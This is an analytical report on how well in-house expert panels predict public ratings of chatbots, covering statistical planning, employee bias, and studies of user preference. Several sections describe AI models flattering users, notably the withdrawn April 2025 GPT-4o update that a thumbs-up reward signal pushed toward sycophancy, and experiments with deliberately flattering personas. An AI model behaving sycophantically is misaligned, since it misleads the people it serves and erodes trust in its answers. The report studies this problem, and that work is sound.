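| Chatbot | Warmth | Accuracy | Public's overall score | Panel's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
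| Hazel | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.05 | 3.45 |
| Larch | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.65 | 3.85 |

The public prefers Hazel by 0.4 stars and the panel prefers Larch by 0.4. The panel's scores are 0.2 stars lower on average, so a company might add 0.2 to both. It would then predict a public score of 3.65 for Hazel and 4.05 for Larch, but the public's actual scores are the reverse. Multiplying both panel scores by the same amount would also leave Larch ahead. A formula that turned high panel scores into low public ones would fit these two chatbots, but it would also predict a high public score for a chatbot that is both cold and inaccurate.

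The company could do better by asking the panel to score warmth and accuracy separately, then weighting those scores as the public does. This works only if both groups notice the same things. Suppose instead that the public cares about accuracy as much as the panel does, but overlooks Hazel's mistakes and gives it 4.5 for accuracy. The public's overall scores would then be 4.5 for Hazel and 3.85 for Larch. The public would still prefer Hazel, but because it missed the mistakes, not because it gives accuracy less weight.

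The company can find out which reason applies by pointing out Hazel's mistakes and asking people to choose again. People who had overlooked the mistakes would switch to Larch, and those who care more about warmth would stay with Hazel.

In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of conversations in which two chatbots made the same diagnosis of a cold, a small child's diarrhoea or a headache. One chatbot followed clinical guidelines. The other recommended antibiotics, an antidiarrhoeal drug or an injection, which Indian doctors often give even though the guidelines advise against it. Overall, 54% of people mostly preferred the chatbot that broke the guidelines, which was not significantly more than half. People with a degree were much more likely to prefer the guideline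 advice (64%) than those with no more than twelve years of schooling (28%).

Raghunath and colleagues then showed another 100 people the guideline advice with a short explanation, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice. Many people in the first group may therefore have lacked information rather than wanted unnecessary drugs. But some participants took the explanation as a sign that the chatbot was well educated, and the rival chatbot gave no reasons, so a confident explanation of bad advice might have been just as persuasive.

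### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known disagreement between a company's experts and its users concerned the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal (a score that steers a model's training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

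Before the launch, the company had three main sources of evidence about how people would find the model's behaviour.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Performance in maths, coding and chat, and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's written principles | Some felt it was slightly off |
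| A/B test | A small number of users' thumbs up and down, choices between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. The company considered holding the update back based on the testers' comments alone, but decided to trust the users. It released the update on Thursday and Friday, April 24 and 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

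OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong decision and thinks the testers had noticed something important. That is fair, but their warning was vague, since no tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they had misgivings about every update, the company could have learned very little from their misgivings about this one.

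The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. The test could show that users liked that week's answers, but not whether the model was encouraging them to act on impulse or feeding their anger.

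OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to its experts' hands-on testing and to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It planned to let volunteers try some models before launch and comment on them directly.

### How much users like flattery

Experiments suggest that people sometimes prefer flattery, but not reliably enough to make their ratings a poor guide to chatbots in general. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas: an objective one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly flattering one, a strongly flattering one, and an ordinary one with no special instructions. They first tested the personas on factual questions while a user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The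 objective persona was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly flattering one 9%.

About 400 people then used one of the personas, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get comments on emails they had written. They rated the objective persona, which lacked the model's usual agreeableness, less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate the flattering personas significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable and sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time in one test.

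Naveed and Fain describe this as a gap between accuracy and approval, but the raters had little chance to benefit from the extra accuracy. The question of whether a four-day week should be standard has no correct answer, and the finished emails did not differ detectably in quality between personas. An expert could reasonably prefer the objective persona for its accuracy under pressure, while a user who wanted help with an email could reasonably find it no more useful and less pleasant.

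People seem to like agreement more when they are talking about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

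The remaining 45% chose one of the others. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a similar division in posts by ChatGPT users. Some valued the chatbot's affirming style and used it for emotional support, while others complained that its praise was meaningless because it would validate any position.

Agreement is not always flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between answers, including votes from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. An expert who marks down every answer that agrees with the user would therefore penalise some correct answers.

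### Endorsement that lay raters overlook

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay raters could spot a subtler form of flattery. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

Chi and colleagues were most interested in replies that endorsed the writer's view of events. A reply could do this by agreeing with the writer's explanation of what had happened or moral judgment of other people, or by intensifying the emotion. Two AI judges found more endorsement when the model replied as a friend than when it replied as a therapist, although it comforted the writer more in both roles than it did without a role. As a therapist, it more often suggested another way of looking at the situation.

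Two raters with clinical training then marked these behaviours in 60 of the replies. Separately, 94 adults recruited online each read one post and its three replies, marked the same behaviours and rated how helpful each reply was. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, counting each of the three behaviours in a reply separately. By majority vote, the lay raters found 18 of these (60%). Where the trained raters agreed there was no endorsement, the lay raters also agreed in 86% of cases. The lay raters found the three roles about equally helpful, averaging 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

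Chi and colleagues conclude that preference ratings have a blind spot. Their conclusion has some merit, but the trained raters are an unreliable standard. They agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. The average lay rating agreed with the average trained rating about as well, at 0.41. Averaging helps the second figure, because individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another (0.08). Even so, a third trained rater might also have missed many of the 30 instances. With only 30 instances, the 95% interval around the 60% runs from 42% to 75%. The lay raters found 67% of the instances in which a reply offered another perspective, so it is not clear that endorsement was any harder to see.

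The similar helpfulness ratings are even weaker evidence. Across all the replies, the friend agreed with the writer's explanation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. If raters had noticed every such case and taken off a whole point for it, the friend's average would have fallen by just 0.13 points relative to the therapist's. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat averages less than 0.5 points apart as equivalent, so the averages could have looked similar even if the raters had missed nothing.

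Endorsement can also be the right response. Someone cheated by their landlord may need to hear that they have been wronged. Chi and colleagues accept this, and did not measure whether endorsement made anyone feel or act worse.

### Advice for survivors of abuse

Errors in practical advice are easier to verify than errors in emotional support, and they can put people in danger. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of phones, trackers, shared accounts and other technology to watch, harass or control a partner. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected survivors' questions about this abuse and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots designed for people in abusive relationships, Ruth and Aimee.

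Two researchers checked the answers against trusted sources and rated their accuracy, completeness and safety. They found 86% of the answers to genuine requests for help lacking in at least one respect. Separately, 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse rated how confident they would be in following an answer and how difficult it would be to follow.

Prakash and colleagues found no difference between survivors' ratings of the answers that experts called perfect and their ratings of the rest. But only 22 of the rated answers were perfect by the experts' standard, including two from Aimee. The researchers also divided the answers by chatbot, which left very small groups. They acknowledge that the small sample may explain the lack of a difference. The result rules out an overwhelming preference for the perfect answers, but not a modest one.

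The experts judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, more than for any other chatbot. Survivors nevertheless had the most confidence in Aimee, at 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3, though its lead over Claude and GPT-4o was small enough to be chance. Only Ruth clearly stood out in the survivors' ratings. They had the least confidence in it, at 1.98, and the experts found inaccuracies in a larger share of its answers than of any other chatbot's, so the two groups' views of Ruth were fairly close.

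In their comments, the experts and the survivors noticed different things. The experts found 21 answers that recommended a VPN, a service that hides a user's network address, for problems it cannot solve, such as spyware already on a phone. Most people would have trouble catching that mistake. Survivors knew which steps they could take. One pointed out that getting a separate phone plan would be hard when a spouse pays the bills, and that asking for one could start an argument.

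Survivors also complained 71 times that answers were overwhelming, and 41 of those complaints were about Ruth, which gave one answer of 692 words. An expert checking for completeness may want every relevant step included, but a frightened person may not read them all. Both groups did share a major worry that following the advice might provoke the abuser. Survivors raised this 72 times, and the experts found 80 answers that should have warned about it but did not.

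The experts and survivors were answering different questions. Prakash and colleagues had only survivors judge whether advice was usable, because they thought this required experience of abuse. A survivor can feel confident about following advice that an expert correctly calls unsafe, without either of them misjudging what they were asked to rate.

### What patients and coaching clients want

Medical studies have also found that experts and laypeople rate different qualities of an answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 health questions from Reddit. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople rated all three about equally well for trustworthiness, ease of understanding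 and how easily they could act on the advice.

The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be the ones that laypeople found harder to understand. Patients can benefit from a correct answer only if they can follow it. The results don't show that the laypeople could not tell good medicine from bad, because only the physicians rated accuracy and only the laypeople rated ease of understanding. A fuller study would ask both groups to rate both qualities and would include more than ten laypeople.

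Experts sometimes rate chatbots more favourably than the public does. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) compared clinicians' and patients' ratings of conversations with AMIE, a medical chatbot, in a primary care clinic. Where both groups used the same criteria, clinicians tended to give higher ratings, though most patients were also favourable. Clinicians cannot tell from reading a conversation, even a well-conducted one, whether the patient trusted the chatbot. On a separate questionnaire, patients were most often neutral about the chatbot's honesty and whether it would keep their information confidential.

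In the health-coaching study by Srinivas and colleagues, coaches and users answered the same questions but agreed only weakly to moderately. For example, their agreement was 0.48 on both goal-setting and the working relationship.

One result seems to show a conflict between professional advice and what users want. Srinivas and colleagues interviewed coaches, who recommended finding out why a client wants to reach a goal, but users were less satisfied with chatbots that helped them explore their motivation. Each extra point for exploring motivation, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.15 points less satisfaction when other ratings were equal.

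Users seem to have disliked waiting for advice more than talking about their motivation, so they may not have objected to the coaches' principle. The researchers gave two of the five chatbots instructions based on the coaches' advice. One asked a long series of questions before it recommended anything, and no more than 10% of users ranked it first or second on any core coaching skill. The other made suggestions earlier and was the most popular, with 42% of users ranking it first. A panel that simply gave credit for exploring motivation could have missed this difference.

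### Groups that agree only among themselves

The most extreme disagreement comes from ratings of news summaries, not chatbots. In the SummEval ratings that Narayanan analysed, the crowd workers were consistent with one another, but their average scores barely correlated with the experts' on any of the four qualities rated. The best straight-line formula for predicting the crowd's scores from the experts' would therefore give every summary nearly the same score.

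Weak English doesn't explain why the workers disagreed with the experts, because the workers were screened native speakers. Nor does summary length, which had little to do with their ratings. The workers also tended to give the same summary similar scores on every quality, but that doesn't explain the disagreement either, because even their overall scores barely correlated with the experts'.

Narayanan also had AI models of different sizes rate the summaries. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for one 64 times larger, but correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05. A company could therefore train an automatic judge to imitate its experts more closely without making the judge any better at predicting the public's ratings.

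Narayanan does not say that either group was right. The crowd workers' ratings depended mainly on the article being summarized, so they may have been rating the story rather than the summary. If so, their scores are not evidence that the public prefers different summaries from the experts.

The reversal is clearer in fiction, because both groups answered the same question. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers chose between passages by human writers and by AI. When the AI worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the others preferred the AI passages for writing quality.

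*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) shows how much such a result depends on the AI. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each group preferred the human writing for quality. The percentages for lay readers and the fine-tuned AI were calculated from the differences the study reports.

| AI's preparation | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 83% | 44% |
| Further training on one author's books | 38% | 31% |

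When the AI was only given a prompt, experts preferred the human writers' work, while lay readers preferred the AI's. After the AI was trained further, both groups preferred its writing. The researchers suggest that the training removed clichés and overly ornamental language, which the experts had disliked more than the lay readers did. A disagreement between a company's experts and its users may likewise disappear with the next version of its chatbot, so the company should compare the two groups again before assuming that their tastes differ permanently.

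### Evidence that could settle a disagreement

When an expert panel prefers Larch and the public prefers Hazel, the public may be missing errors and flattery. The useless VPN advice fits this explanation, as do the factual mistakes that some Chatbot Arena voters overlooked. But the experts may be missing what users want, such as an answer short enough to follow or a suggestion without a long series of questions first. Both explanations can apply to the same chatbot. More ratings of the same kind will not show which matters more, because each group would probably repeat its opinion.

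A better test is to measure what happens to people afterwards. The company could choose an outcome in advance, assign users to Hazel or Larch at random, and see whether the public's favourite or the panel's does better. The outcome could be the quality of the finished document for writing help, or how much people exercise a month later for health coaching. For abuse advice, it would be unethical to test answers that experts consider dangerous on people, so the experts' safety judgments have to come first.

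There are few studies of this kind, and their results are mixed. In the longest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or had no AI conversations. People with the agreeable chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot, a possible harm that their ratings of the chatbot did not reflect.

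The effect on social satisfaction was small, and people with the agreeable chatbot did not spend detectably less time with others. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, which the researchers had planned to examine but not as a main test, so the result needs repeating. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, a company would need about 400 people for each chatbot, which is far more than most expert panels have but not many for an A/B test.

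In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots that sought a relationship with the user improved people's mood by 2.5 percentage points more than chatbots that avoided one. The benefit faded over repeated conversations, and people's longer-term psychological and social health did not improve. Ratings from a first conversation would have overstated these chatbots' benefit. In the email study by Naveed and Fain, by contrast, an expert who objected to the flattery would have been right that it was present, but could not have shown that it measurably harmed the emails.

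A cheaper option is to ask users to rate the same advice again a few weeks later, once they know how it turned out. If people who loved Hazel's answer about a tax refund lower their rating after the tax office rejects the claim, their first rating didn't reflect something that mattered to them. If they got the refund and are still happy, the panel may have objected to an error with no practical effect. The company should try to reach everyone it asked the first time, to avoid a self-selected sample.

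Later outcomes cannot settle every disagreement. The trained readers and the public could know everything about how an AI wrote a story and still disagree about whether it was good. Someone may also know that an agreeable chatbot is slightly bad for their social life and decide that the comfort is worth it.

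## Deciding what an in-house panel can be used for

A panel that disagrees with the public about some chatbots can still be reliable enough for some decisions. Deciding to drop a chatbot that almost everyone dislikes requires much less agreement with the public than predicting a public score to within a tenth of a star.

| Decision | What the panel has to get right | Evidence the company needs first | Can the panel decide alone? |
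|---|---|---|---|
| Drop clearly weak versions | The order of versions that differ a lot | High rank correlation with the public on similar versions | Yes |
| Choose between two close versions | The order of versions that hardly differ | Agreement with the public on earlier close pairs, and thousands of conversations | Rarely |
| Launch only if the public would give 4.0 or more | The public's score | A recent bridging study that includes chatbots near 4.0 | Only if the translated score is well clear of 4.0 |
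| Announce that users are satisfied | Nothing, because the claim is about users | Ratings from a random sample of users | No |
| Find faults that users overlook | Whether a fault is there | A test on conversations with known faults | Yes, with the right expertise |

### Dropping clearly weak versions

A few hundred conversations are usually enough to reject weak versions. Suppose panel members hold 400 conversations with the current version and 400 with a new one. If ratings vary as much as they did in the 2017 Alexa Prize, with a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.11 stars. The panel's tastes add more error. In the earlier example of a panel that correlated with the public at 0.93, they shifted each chatbot's score by about 0.12 stars, or 0.17 for the difference between two chatbots. The two errors combine to about 0.20 stars.

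If the company drops any new version that the in-house panel scores at least 0.4 stars below the current one, it will drop only about 2% of the versions that the public likes as much as the current one. It will drop 93% of those that the public rates 0.7 stars lower, but only 69% of those rated 0.5 stars lower.

### Choosing between two close versions

Small differences take far more conversations to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for planning comparisons of AI models on test questions, and the same reasoning applies to ratings. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ the smallest difference the company wants to detect, the number of conversations it needs with each version is

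n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.1, *n* is about 3,500.

| Conversations per version | Smallest difference the company can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 stars |
| 300 | 0.34 stars |
| 1,000 | 0.19 stars |
| 3,500 | 0.10 stars |

With 300 conversations per version, a real difference of 0.1 stars would be statistically significant only 13% of the time, and the worse version would get the higher average 21% of the time. Many published studies are also too small to detect small differences. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card and colleagues (2020) simulated three people rating 100 items, the most common design for human ratings at a major 2019 conference on language technology. That design was too small to reliably detect a true difference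 of less than a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 stars on a scale of one to five.

A panel of 300 can detect smaller differences if every member rates both versions, because each person's strictness then cancels out. Suppose strictness has a standard deviation of 0.9 stars and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 1.2, for a combined standard deviation of 1.5. With one conversation per person per version, the panel could reliably detect a difference of 0.27 stars. To reliably detect a difference of 0.1 stars, each member would need eight conversations with each version, or 16 in all.

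Even that assumes everyone prefers the better version by the same amount. Some people will prefer the other one, and more conversations with the same 300 people won't show what a different 300 would have thought. If people's preferences have a standard deviation of more than 0.62 stars, 300 people cannot reliably detect a difference of 0.1, however many conversations they hold. Analysts can miss this if they treat 2,400 ratings from 300 people as independent. Miller found a similar problem on a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping.

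Having the panel rate more conversations also doesn't correct for differences between its taste and the public's. If taste shifts the panel's score for each version by 0.12 stars, and the public's ratings of the two versions differ by 0.1 stars, the panel would prefer the version the public rates lower 28% of the time, even with unlimited conversations. The error may be smaller for two versions of the same chatbot, since they share many of the habits that the panel likes or dislikes. A company can check this by comparing its panel's past choices with the results of user tests.

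If a company has to launch one of two versions and can easily switch later, it could choose the one with the higher average panel rating. With 300 conversations per version, and allowing for both kinds of error, this would pick the public's favourite about 68% of the time. When it picked the wrong version, the public's average rating would be only 0.1 stars lower than for the other one. Stronger evidence is worth paying for when the new version is expensive to run or hard to withdraw.

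### Targets, public claims and hidden faults

To predict whether a chatbot would reach a target score with the public, the company needs a margin on either side of the target. The constant shift fitted to the five invented chatbots had a typical error of 0.21 stars on chatbots left out of the fit. If that figure is right, the company can be about 95% confident that the public's average would reach 4.0 when the translated score is 4.35 or more, and similarly confident that it would not when the translated score is 3.65 or less. For scores in between, the company should ask the public. A real company with data on only five chatbots should use a wider margin.

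A panel score translated into a public rating is also a forecast. A company that tells customers "our users give this chatbot 4.2 stars" needs ratings from users, even if its panel's forecasts have always been accurate.

When a panel's task is to find faults, the company can test it by mixing conversations that contain known faults with sound ones, then counting the faults it misses and the false alarms it raises. Its agreement with the public doesn't matter for this task. A small panel can find common faults, since a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has only a 3% chance, so to find rare but dangerous faults, panel members have to raise the subjects most likely to trigger them.

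### Employees judging their employer's product

Employees might overrate their company's chatbot out of loyalty, or be too used to its quirks to notice them. They may also have tastes in common that customers don't share, and they often know what has just changed in the chatbot. *Tips for Sensory Tests*, an article in the trade magazine Prepared Foods, warns that employees' vested interest in a food, or long familiarity with it, can bias their judgment. It doesn't estimate the size of either effect. The best tests of these risks come from outside the chatbot industry.

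The evidence on loyalty is fairly good, though it concerns forecasts rather than ratings. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets in which employees bet on future events. At Ford, staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design bet on whether possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would attract enough interest in focus groups. They were too optimistic. Features that the market gave less than a 70% chance did much worse than their prices implied, and those with mixed support among employees apparently never reached the required level of interest. Every price started at 50%, so too little trading could have left some prices too high, but the pattern was similar after a feature's first 100 trades.

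In Google's internal betting markets, employees were too optimistic about whether the company would meet its goals. Members of a project's team and their friends were more likely than others to bet on optimistic outcomes, though they made only 10% of the trades. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more profitable bets. In an earlier paper on the same markets, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that new recruits tended to be optimistic and that the optimistic bias was stronger on days when Google's shares rose. A company should therefore exclude the people who built a version of a chatbot from the panel that judges it, and avoid filling the panel with new staff.

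These results suggest that a correction measured on other organisations' chatbots may be wrong for a company's own. They are consistent with the low scores from Amazon's employees, who were rating universities' chatbots. To test the correction, the panel and the public could both rate the company's chatbot and several rivals with the names hidden. If the panel scores the rivals 0.6 stars lower than the public does but the company's chatbot only 0.2 lower, it favours the company's chatbot by 0.4 stars. Loyalty may be one reason, and another may be that employees build chatbots to suit their own tastes.

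Ford asked its staff to predict the focus groups' reactions rather than give their own opinions, partly to reduce bias. Some bias clearly remained, but practice may help. At Google, the optimistic bias in staff bets had disappeared by the end of the period studied, as experienced traders bet against it. Google also gave small prizes for successful trading, and its staff could be frank. When they bet heavily against one of the company's hiring goals, an executive joked about it. A chatbot company could likewise ask panel members to predict the public's score, reward accurate predictions and show members the results.

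*Comparison of Local Vs. National Consumer Panels in a Paired Preference Test* (Caul and Raymond, 1968) reports a more direct test of shared tastes. In it, 89 families of employees at Arthur D. Little, a research and consulting firm, and 249 families from across the United States tried the same two toothpastes. Both groups preferred the same toothpaste and gave similar spreads of scores. The similar scores are the stronger evidence of shared tastes, because with only two products the groups had an even chance of preferring the same one. The results might not apply to engineers rating a chatbot they helped to build, because the toothpastes were labelled only with code letters and the firm had chosen employees who were good at describing flavours.

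Familiarity with a chatbot could raise or lower an in-house panel's ratings, but this is mostly presumption. Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch, in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, propose that people responsible for innovation prefer familiar ideas even while looking for new ones. Employees might similarly prefer their own chatbot's style, or they might grow tired of it. Survey researchers call the effect of repeated participation *panel conditioning*. Bastian, Eggett and Jefferies (2014), in *Panel Conditioning*, note that frequent participants in some kinds of survey answer differently from occasional ones. A company can measure this effect by comparing how new and long-standing panel members rate the same chatbots.

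Knowing what changed about a chatbot could also affect ratings, since false descriptions changed people's first impressions in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues. An employee who knows that engineers shortened the chatbot's answers may reward brevity and overlook what the answers now leave out. The company could tell a random half of the panel about the change and compare their ratings with the other half's.

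### A protocol for approving a panel

A company can approve a panel for one decision at a time, as follows:

1. **State the decision.** "Should we drop this version?" and "Will the public give it 4.0?" need different evidence.
2. **Set the acceptable error before collecting any ratings.** For example, the panel may drop no more than 5% of versions that users like as much as the current one, or its translated scores must be within 0.3 stars of the public's nine times in ten. If managers choose the limit afterwards, they may choose one that lets them launch.
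3. **Run the bridging study.** The chatbots should be about as similar as those the panel will have to judge.
4. **Write down the limits of use.** These should cover the products, languages and range of scores in the study, and give a date when the approval expires.
5. **Repeat the study when the model, the panel or the users change.** A new conversational style, a large intake of panel members or a launch in another country would each be a good reason.

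If a repeat of the study finds no significant difference in the gap, the gap may still have changed, because a small study often misses a real change. In an *equivalence test*, analysts start by assuming that the gap has changed by at least a chosen margin, then check whether the data rule out a change that large in either direction. *User Evaluation of a Multi-dimensional Statistical Dialogue System* (2019) used such a test to compare versions of a dialogue system on 982 conversations with users.

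Suppose the company sets a margin of 0.2 stars, and the gap between panel and public seems to have moved by 0.05 stars. If the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.08 to 0.18, the company can keep its old correction. If it runs from −0.15 to 0.25, the change could be zero or more than 0.2 stars, so the company needs more ratings.

### Signs of a failing panel

Between bridging studies, the company should watch for these signs:

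- User tests overturn the panel's choices more often than expected. If the panel should be right nine times in ten, three reversals in ten choices could be bad luck, but five would happen by chance only about once in 600 times.
- The gap between the panel's and the public's ratings of an unchanged chatbot moves outside the margin.
- Panel members agree more with one another but less with the public, perhaps because they have discussed the chatbots and adopted the same standards.
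- Nearly all the scores are the same, or members miss the bad conversations that testers have planted.
- The newest version scores higher when members know which one it is.
- Members who disliked the product have stopped taking part.

Any of these is a reason to suspend use of the panel for decisions that depend on matching the public's ratings. The panel could still look for faults, unless it has also begun to miss the planted ones.

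### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new chatbot to employees first, then to some users, then to everyone. Amazon opened its third Alexa Prize contest to a group of employees on October 28, 2019, and to all Alexa customers in the United States on December 2. According to Gabriel and colleagues, the public had two months to give the teams feedback before the first competitive round began in February 2020.

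Once the chatbot is safe enough for customers, a user test quickly becomes more informative than the panel. Suppose a company has 500,000 conversations a week and gives the new version to a random 5% of its users, producing 25,000 conversations. If users rate a fifth of these, the company gets 5,000 ratings, enough to detect a difference of 0.1 stars from the current version. Users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, but a panel of 300 volunteers would have the same problem and produce far fewer ratings.

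Amazon also sent a small share of its customers to the winner of the 2018 contest, with updated information sources, for comparison. The average rating across all teams had risen from 3.19 in the 2018 semifinals to 3.47 in 2020, but changes in the customers or in Alexa's speech recognition could have contributed to the rise. During the 2020 semifinals, customers rated three of the five eventual finalists above the old winner. Annotators who graded individual replies also rated three of the five above it, though Gabriel and colleagues do not say whether they were the same three.

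### How AI companies combined testers and users in 2025 and 2026

AI companies use similar stages, but the outsiders they consult are not always a sample of the public. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 trusted partners, according to its *Introducing GPT-5.5*. It then released the model to paying ChatGPT users, with developer access to follow. OpenAI had chosen the partners, so their opinions could differ from those of ordinary users.

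xAI went straight to its users for its comparison of Grok 4.1 with the previous model. From November 1 to 14, 2025, it moved a growing share of traffic to early versions of Grok 4.1 without announcing the change, and ran blind comparisons. Users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time. A preference that strong takes only about 90 independent votes to detect, so a modest panel with the public's tastes could have found it too. The secrecy kept publicity from influencing the votes, but it also meant that customers were trying unfinished versions without having volunteered.

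Companies also pay outsiders to look for faults. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026), citing a WIRED investigation, reports that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. This kind of testing can find dangerous answers, but it cannot show how much real teenagers would like a chatbot, because the testers are adults.

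In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that led users to complain that Claude Code, its programming assistant, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic's unusually detailed account, reports that neither its staff's own use nor its automated tests reproduced the problems at first.

The first change made Claude think less by default so that it would answer faster. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic thought this was a good trade, but users said they would rather have the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. Its testers had measured the loss of quality, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

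The second was a bug that made Claude forgetful and repetitive. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, Claude began to discard its earlier reasoning at every turn. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or employees' use of the product, partly because staff had a different version. An internal experiment and a separate change to the display hid the problem, and Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause.

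The third was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after launch.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get. It will also run broader, longer tests on any change that might make Claude less capable, then release the change gradually.
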